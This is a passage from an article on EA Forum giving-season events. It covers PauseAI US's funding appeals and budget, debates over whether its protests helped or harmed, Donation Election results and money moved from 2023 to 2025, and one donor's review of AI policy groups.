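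She also suggested giving directly to individuals, partly to avoid a grantmaker's overheads. A reader replied that EA Funds, which includes the LTFF, had spent only about $700,000 on overheads in a year when it distributed more than $30 million. The reader added that people who earn a lot in order to donate usually do better with tax-deductible gifts. The legal argument is stronger than the one about overheads because it concerns work that large funders would have trouble supporting even if they liked it.

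Elmore said in *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election* that gifts of about $400 to $10,000 had let her quit her job to campaign. In 2023, though, she could not say what more money would fund beyond her own salary. She expected to need employees soon but had not yet decided on a structure or worked out what it would cost.

### PauseAI US's request

By November 2024, PauseAI US had three full-time staff, including Elmore. She appealed for funding in a question session, *AMA: PauseAI US needs money!* (2024). The Survival and Flourishing Fund had made several earlier grants to PauseAI US but gave it nothing in the fund's main round, so the organisation had money only until the end of the year. Elmore asked for $150,000 to keep it running until the middle of 2025.

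Salaries came to $260,000 a year, events to between $7,500 and $15,000, and other operating costs to about $24,000, for a total of just under $300,000. The request was therefore for half a year's costs. The money would pay for a protest every quarter, monthly leafleting and social events, at least two public lobbying events and more meetings with Congress. Nearly nine-tenths of the budget was salaries, so a gift would mainly keep the same three people working longer.

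A reader asked Elmore what would happen if she raised more or less than this. She said that the smallest version of PauseAI US was her alone, on a salary she could live on in the San Francisco Bay Area, and that much of the work of setting it up would not be lost as long as she could keep it running. This answer was more useful to a small donor than the budget, because it showed that the organisation would probably shrink before it closed.

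Another reader was confident about the protests but less confident about the lobbying, since several better-established groups were already talking to Congress. Felix De Simone, who did the lobbying, replied that he had spoken to 16 congressional offices since August, many of which had never heard of the risk of losing control of AI, and that he planned to see more than 50 others in the next six months. He had previously met with about 60 state legislative offices during successful environmental campaigns in Massachusetts and California. Elmore added that her organisation's influence came from its volunteers, and that its more radical demand made other groups' proposals look moderate.

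Readers also asked about the incoming Trump administration and whether public campaigning would polarise the debate. Elmore called PauseAI US "an avowedly bipartisan org" and said that messaging becoming harder was a reason to keep campaigning. This is a reason for someone to make the argument, but it doesn't explain how to stop it from becoming partisan.

One reader asked why the Survival and Flourishing Fund had turned the group down, since a refusal by people who had studied the application might be a warning. Elmore had not yet received feedback. Others suspected a conflict of interest because Jaan Tallinn, who finances the fund, had invested in the AI companies DeepMind and Anthropic, but Tallinn generally does not vote on its grants. Without the feedback, donors could not tell whether the fund had been right to refuse.

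### Whether the work helped or harmed

Critics of MATS might doubt that funding another scholar is worth the price, but some critics of PauseAI US thought its work made things worse. If they were right, a lower price for that work would only mean that each dollar did more harm.

Mikhail Samin, who ran another AI advocacy project, criticised PauseAI in a comment on a post by Michael Dickens, a donor who planned to give the group US $30,000. Samin said PauseAI had misled people when it organised a protest in February 2024 against OpenAI "working with the Pentagon". According to him, OpenAI was only helping a defence research agency with open-source cybersecurity tools and discussing how to prevent suicide among veterans. He said protesters he spoke to had felt deceived when they learned this. He feared that exaggerated claims would make politicians and experts dismiss the real arguments about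 AI risk.

Dickens had already read an exchange between Samin and Elmore about the protest and thought it mattered less than Samin did. He believed a better protest group could have avoided the mistake, but that most would be less competent than PauseAI US. Greg Colbourn, another donor, argued that there was too little time left to reject every imperfect campaign. Samin replied that he was asking for honesty, not inaction.

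Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, raised a worry that would apply even to a scrupulous campaign. He thought the outcome might depend on how much effort AI companies put into safety once AI systems were doing much of the research. An executive might then have to decide whether to assign 10% or 20% of the company's AI researchers to safety, and might choose the lower figure if campaigners had made safety look like something only the company's enemies cared about. Alexander leaned towards supporting campaigns that achieved a lot relative to the goodwill they lost, and preparing for a bigger push later, when the danger would be more obvious.

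Dickens said this had made him less certain, but that it relied on strong assumptions: that making AI safe would be fairly easy, that progress would be gradual, and that company leaders were open to persuasion. Alexander agreed that he was assuming gradual progress. He defended the assumption about company leaders, pointing out that the companies already had safety teams and presumably discussed how large those teams should be.

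Elmore expected most of the benefit of PauseAI US to come from making milder safety measures politically acceptable, and the best case for the group does not depend on it winning a treaty. Hardly anyone else was organising similar protests in the United States, so even a modest effect might be worth the small budget. There is some evidence that protests can have an effect. Dickens cited studies that compared places where rain disrupted a protest with places where it stayed dry, and found the protesters' views slightly more popular in the dry places. He distrusted sociological research in general but found this evidence stronger than he had expected.

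Those studies measure public opinion, whereas Alexander was worried about the opinions of a few executives. Both sides could be right about their own audience, and a donor would then have to judge which audience mattered more. One commenter suggested a bet on whether PauseAI US would have any notable success within five years. Elmore declined, saying that few predictions were both clear enough to test and relevant to whether to donate.

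### The argument about the word "marginal"

Elmore thought effective altruists were misusing the idea of marginal giving. In *EAs forgot what "marginal" means*, published in February 2025, she wrote that a marginal decision should start from what other people are doing now, but that effective altruists often started from a future they had decided was inevitable, which she considered speculation. She also objected to treating old advice, such as keeping quiet about AI risk while rising through government, as if it would always be right. She argued that the best next step could be slow, ordinary political work, and that people were too quick to look for something with a bigger payoff for less effort.

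A reader replied that this was a disagreement about which actions work, not about a word. Elmore insisted it was about the word, because people used "marginal" to hide their assumptions. She said she would be happy if they made the same claims without the word.

Elmore is right that a marginal gift need not go to the cleverest plan, and Alexander's scenario is the kind of forecast she was complaining about. But her own case also depends on a forecast, because nobody can say what a protest changes without predicting what politicians and companies would otherwise do. A clearer definition would make the argument easier to follow, but Alexander and Elmore would still expect different things from the same protest.

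### PauseAI US since the appeal

PauseAI US raised $100,000 through its page on Manifund, two-thirds of its target and about a third of a year's budget. Most of the money came from one person, Colbourn, who had announced a gift of $90,000. Small gifts helped Elmore start a campaign in 2023, but they contributed little to this total.

PauseAI US then became a 501(c)(3) charity, having previously used Manifund's charitable status in return for 5% of its income. This weakened the legal argument for small donors, because foundations could now support the group within the limits on lobbying. A later appeal, *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, projected a yearly budget of $440,000 and aimed to raise $1 million for 2026. The projected budget was in line with the previous year's but about 50% more than the annual costs in the November 2024 request. The Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026),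 published in May, records a grant of $200,000, and Elmore has also named the Survival and Flourishing Fund as a funder. She has said that, for political reasons, Open Philanthropy would not support the group.

PauseAI US's donation page now divides its work into media (including protests), volunteer groups and grassroots lobbying. Its 2024 appeal named only protests and lobbying. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* describes how one person left the conference more supportive of the movement, having found its strategy more reasonable than expected. That person was already interested enough to attend, so the favourable account does little to answer Samin or Alexander.

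Elmore has since given up on persuading the Forum. In *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye*, she said that trying to change effective altruism from the inside was as mistaken as trying to change AI companies that way, and that she would stop using her account. PauseAI, the separate international organisation, still asks for funding on the Forum, and said in a 2026 appeal there that its money would run out that October.

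## How useful donors found the posts

A marginal funding post can help donors choose a better charity, win the organisation votes in the Donation Election, or bring it money. There is some evidence on each effect, but very little of it separates AI safety posts from other posts, or Marginal Funding Week from the rest of the giving season.

### Whether donors changed their minds

After the 2023 election, the Forum team asked voters whether the season's activities had changed their donation priorities. According to *Why people voted the way they did* (Lizka, 2023), 184 said no, 94 said a bit, 14 said noticeably, 2 said totally and 48 left the question blank. (These counts add up to 342, one more than the number of voters.) About a third of voters reported some change, but only 16, or fewer than 5%, reported more than a small one.

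This was not all due to the marginal funding posts. The question covered the whole season, and many voters said they had been swayed by a separate post arguing that animal welfare charities do far more good per dollar than global health charities. The voters had also chosen to take part. One reader calculated that they made up about 8% of the Forum's monthly users, and they had probably read more of the posts than other users had.

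Voters whose priorities had changed tended to give more points to the Animal Welfare Fund, Rethink Priorities and ALLFED, which researches how to feed people after a global catastrophe. They gave fewer to MIRI. MIRI had not written a marginal funding post, which might have reduced its support, but the general shift towards animal welfare would explain the difference just as well. Lizka warned that the sample was small and that these voters were probably unusual in other ways.

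The comments left by 74 voters give a better idea of how the posts affected their decisions. One voter found the posts "super interesting" and gave Rethink Priorities more points because its post described research they considered promising. Another read most of the season's posts and decided to donate to Rethink Priorities that year. A third moved Rethink Priorities up and the EA Infrastructure Fund down, having at first been misled by the fund's name. Others said they had relied on opinions they held before the season.

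One voter "would have LOVED" more debate about choices such as the LTFF versus ALLFED. The format was badly suited to this because each organisation described its own plans and had little reason to discuss anyone else's. Donors had to work out for themselves how lie detectors for language models compared with emergency food supplies.

Some voters doubted that AI safety needed their money. One thought ALLFED was the only charity working on extinction risks where individual donations mattered much, because the others lacked talent more than money. Another thought projects to reduce global catastrophic risks were hard to evaluate and not short of money at the time. Several people who worked on reducing such risks wanted to give to other causes, some because they thought those causes needed money more and their own needed labour more. Apart Research's near-closure in 2025 suggests that the doubters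 were too confident, at least about small organisations. *A case for donating to AI risk reduction* argued that individual donors could still help, and a commenter there said they could make a big difference to PauseAI US.

### How AI safety groups did in the votes

In 2023 each voter divided points among the candidates. The organisers scaled the points so that every voter counted equally, removed the candidate with the lowest total, and rescaled each voter's remaining points. They repeated this until three candidates were left: Rethink Priorities, the Animal Welfare Fund, and a fund for new charities started by Charity Entrepreneurship.

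Candidates working on risk reduction drew 22% of the initial points, compared with 30% each for animal welfare and for organisations that work across causes, and 18% for global health. AI safety's own share was smaller, because the risk-reduction group included ALLFED and a biosecurity organisation. The risk-reduction candidates would have shared about $7,700 if the organisers had divided the pot by initial points, but they got nothing under the three-winner rule. The LTFF came fourth when Lizka roughly recounted the votes as rankings, and she tentatively suggested dropping the three-winner limit in future elections.

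In 2024, voters ranked the candidates instead. The organisers repeatedly removed the candidate with the fewest first-place votes and passed those votes to each voter's next choice, until three candidates were left. *2024 Donation Election Results* (2024) gives these figures for the winners and the three closest runners-up.

| Candidate | Result | Voters who ranked it | First-place votes |
|---|---|---|---|
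| Shrimp Welfare Project | Won | 260 | 36 |
| EA Animal Welfare Fund | Won | 251 | 60 |
| Rethink Priorities | Won | 249 | 32 |
| Wild Animal Initiative | Lost | 192 | 24 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | Lost | 187 | 44 |
| PauseAI US | Lost | 166 | 43 |

PauseAI US had more first-place votes than two of the winners, but fewer people ranked it at all. About a quarter of those who ranked it put it first, twice the proportion for Rethink Priorities. It needed more second and third choices from supporters of other candidates.

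PauseAI US also had committed opponents. Of the 44 people who ranked all of the nearly 40 candidates, ten put it last. No other candidate had more than five last places, and the average was about one. One reader took this as evidence that a surprisingly large minority thought PauseAI US did harm, but another cautioned that people who rank every charity are probably not typical voters. Ten is a small number, but the result fits the dispute over the group's protests, and a more detailed budget would not have won those voters over.

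Several readers objected to the counting method because it ignores a voter's lower preferences until their higher choices are eliminated. One of them recounted the 2024 ballots using every preference and got the same three winners in a different order, so the method does not seem to have kept PauseAI US from winning. The organisers used rankings again in 2025, and the Animal Welfare Fund, the Shrimp Welfare Project and the Against Malaria Foundation won. No organisation devoted to AI safety has won in any of the three years, though Rethink Priorities, which won twice, does some AI work.

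The votes are little evidence of whether the posts helped. From 2024, every candidate had to publish a post or comment to be eligible, so there were no candidates without one to compare with.

### How much money the event moved

The election pot shrank each year. The last row of the table is the pot minus CEA's match, assuming donors used all the matching money.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
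| Voters | 341 | 485 | 314 |
| Paid to winners | $34,856 | $25,599 | $15,213 |
| Matching money | $5,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| Given by donors | $29,856 | $15,599 | $10,213 |

Elsewhere, the organisers give the totals as $30,000 for 2023 and around $15,000 for 2024. These differ from the payouts because they are the amounts before matching.

The 2024 match was larger because CEA added a second $5,000 late in the election. Staff thought there was only a 20% chance that donors would use all of it, so they considered it a real incentive. The payouts suggest that donors did use it all. The standard match is a weaker reason to give. *Donation Election Fund* said in 2025 that giving $20 was unlikely to add $40 to the pot, because other donors would soon have claimed the matching money anyway.

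Direct gifts to the charities were probably worth more than the pot, but they are much harder to count. The organisers' estimate for 2023, $23,500 to $1.24 million, is too wide to be of much use. For 2024 they first estimated $74,000 to $85,000 on top of the election money. They expected this to be a significant underestimate because they lacked key data on some of the most popular candidates, including the Animal Welfare Fund and Rethink Priorities. When they announced the 2025 season, they gave a new figure for 2024 of $130,000 to $150,000.

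They did not explain the increase. Including the election pot would have raised the first estimate to only about $100,000 to $111,000, so the pot cannot account for all of it. The missing data may have arrived later. The new figure also covers all organisations that posted during the season, not only those in the election.

The organisers estimated that the 2023 season cost $30,000 to $35,000, mostly in staff time, and thought 2024 had cost about the same or slightly less. These estimates exclude the time charities spent writing their posts.

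One reader used these figures to work out how much good the 2024 season's donations had to do to justify its cost. The reader added the $14,200 given to the pot and $79,500 in other donations (the midpoint of the organisers' first estimate), for a total of $93,700. The season cost $30,000, so it moved $3.12 for every dollar spent. If donors would otherwise have done no good with that money, the season broke even as long as each dollar it moved did at least 32% as much good as a dollar of its costs could have done elsewhere.

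But the reader suspected that most donors would have given anyway, to worse charities. In that case only the improvement counts. If a donor moves $100 from one charity to another, and the first is 90% as good as the second, the switch does as much good as a new $10 gift to the second. If every donor had made a switch like this, the $93,700 would have been worth only $9,370, less than a third of the cost. Breaking even would have required the donors' previous choices to be at most 68% as good as their new ones, assuming the new charities were as good as anything else CEA could have spent its money on. With the later estimate of about $140,000, the limit rises to 79%.

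Effective altruists generally think that charities differ by much more than this, so the season could easily have passed the test if it moved people from ordinary charities to very good ones. It is harder to tell whether it passed if donors only switched from one AI safety group to another, because nobody can measure the difference between those groups well enough.

No published estimate shows how much of the money went to AI safety. MATS has reported that individual gifts made through Manifund paid for about 11 of its scholars. At the prices it gave Forum readers in 2023 and 2024, that many places would have cost between $231,000 and $385,000, far more than any of the election pots. So individuals can together pay for a noticeable number of places, but the Forum posts may have had little to do with these gifts, because Manifund has its own users and displays projects all year.

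### One donor's search

Michael Dickens, the donor who planned to give $30,000 to PauseAI US, published his reasoning for choosing among AI policy and advocacy groups in November 2024. His gift would have been larger than that year's election pot. His account shows how much more information a careful donor needed than the marginal funding posts provided.

He first decided that policy work was a better use of money than technical research. He guessed that making advanced AI safe through research might cost $100 billion and that the world would spend only about $1 billion, though he was very uncertain about both numbers. A donation to research matters most if total spending ends up close to what is needed, which he thought unlikely. His rough model made policy about three times as cost-effective. He admitted that he had decided before building the model, and that the model would favour research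 if research had close to an even chance of succeeding without government intervention.

Dickens would have preferred to follow an expert grantmaker, but most of those he found focused on technical research. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, recommended AI policy groups, but its seven recommendations included his three least favourite organisations. So he reviewed 28 groups himself, spending one or two hours on each and stopping as soon as he found a reason not to donate. He read their reports and draft legislation, looked at who else had funded them, and asked some of them about their finances. Mikhail Samin shared plans with him privately, and Samin's AI Safety and Governance Fund became Dickens's first choice, with PauseAI US second.

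Only two of the 28, PauseAI US and the Existential Risk Observatory, were among the AI safety groups that took part in the 2024 week. Anyone relying on that week's posts would have missed four of his top five.

He did find funding appeals useful, but mainly those on Manifund. Some were "way higher quality than what I'm used to", and he wondered whether the site's questions led to better answers. Lightcone Infrastructure's appeal convinced him that the organisation could compete with his top choices, and he gave it $200 just for writing the appeal so well. He would not fund an organisation if he couldn't tell what it was doing, but he also saw a drawback in judging groups by what they published, because explaining their work took time away from doing it.

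Dickens's method led to some mistakes. He wrote that MIRI aimed its advocacy at the general public, and someone from MIRI replied that it also worked with policymakers. He corrected the post but left MIRI in fifth place. He had also described the Centre for the Governance of AI as doing mostly technical research, and when readers challenged this, he conceded that it looked wrong.

One reader said he should have sent his notes to the organisations before publishing, especially because policy groups often cannot discuss their work in public. Another thought it was fair to judge groups on what they had chosen to tell small donors, and that having to contact 28 of them would put people off writing such reviews. A third replied that small organisations are not that strategic about what they disclose and would happily answer an email. The MIRI correction supports the third reader, because MIRI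 supplied in one comment a fact that a donor had missed after an hour or two of looking.

Dickens had written the kind of comparison the 2023 voter wanted, and other donors used it. One returned to it several times while planning their gifts. Another tended to disagree with his ranking but said his analysis had raised some problems with organisations they supported. They said it would make them think more for themselves, or at least put his points to the people whose judgement they relied on. People who disagreed with his conclusions could still use his research because he gave his reasons and often his level of confidence.

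### The event since 2024

For 2025 the organisers offered charities a guide to writing a good marginal funding post and built a separate page to display the posts. They designed the page for people who did not normally read the Forum and hoped it would be "the page you can send to your Mum" (*Marginal Funding Week 2025*). Tremlett and Valerie (2025) also set out each candidate's key numbers in tables grouped by cause in *Meet the Candidates*. They wrote the tables with help from GPT-5 and promised to add $10 to the election fund for each person who spotted an error.

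AI safety groups were still a small minority of the roughly 50 participants on the new page. They included Talos Network, CEEALAR and Forethought, which studies how to manage the arrival of AI systems far more capable than people. MATS answered in the question thread. Rethink Priorities, which planned new work on AI strategy, also took part.

Some of these appeals answered questions that readers had had to ask in earlier years. CEEALAR gave a minimum of £30,000 for urgent roof repairs and a full 2026 budget of £270,000, which included a three-month AI safety fellowship. Forethought explained why large funders had not already met its needs. Longview Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving had endorsed it and were recommending it to donors, but its work was unusual and it relied mostly on private donors who could not easily fill the gap. One reader quoted in *Donation Election 2025* thanked the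 organisations for avoiding "donor-grabby messaging".

However, the number of Forum users who voted in the election and the amount donated both fell by about a third from 2024, and only 44 people gave to the pot. The new page may have reached donors elsewhere, whose gifts would not appear in those figures.

The 2026 giving season went ahead in some form. Chen (2026) published *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* on 26 November for Funding Strategy Week, another of the season's events. Tremlett had planned to start Marginal Funding Week ten days earlier, so it had probably taken place by then, unless the organisers changed the order.

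One of Chen's questions was what would happen to AI safety funding if the leading AI companies lost most of their value, since he suspected that Moskovitz, Tallinn and other large funders had much of their wealth tied to AI. Small donors who earn their money in other industries might then matter more than their usual share of the funding suggests. But one commenter thought that a crash might also make the money less important. Another had heard Anthropic employees say that a slowdown in AI would bring down the whole economy, which would leave small donors with less to give too.
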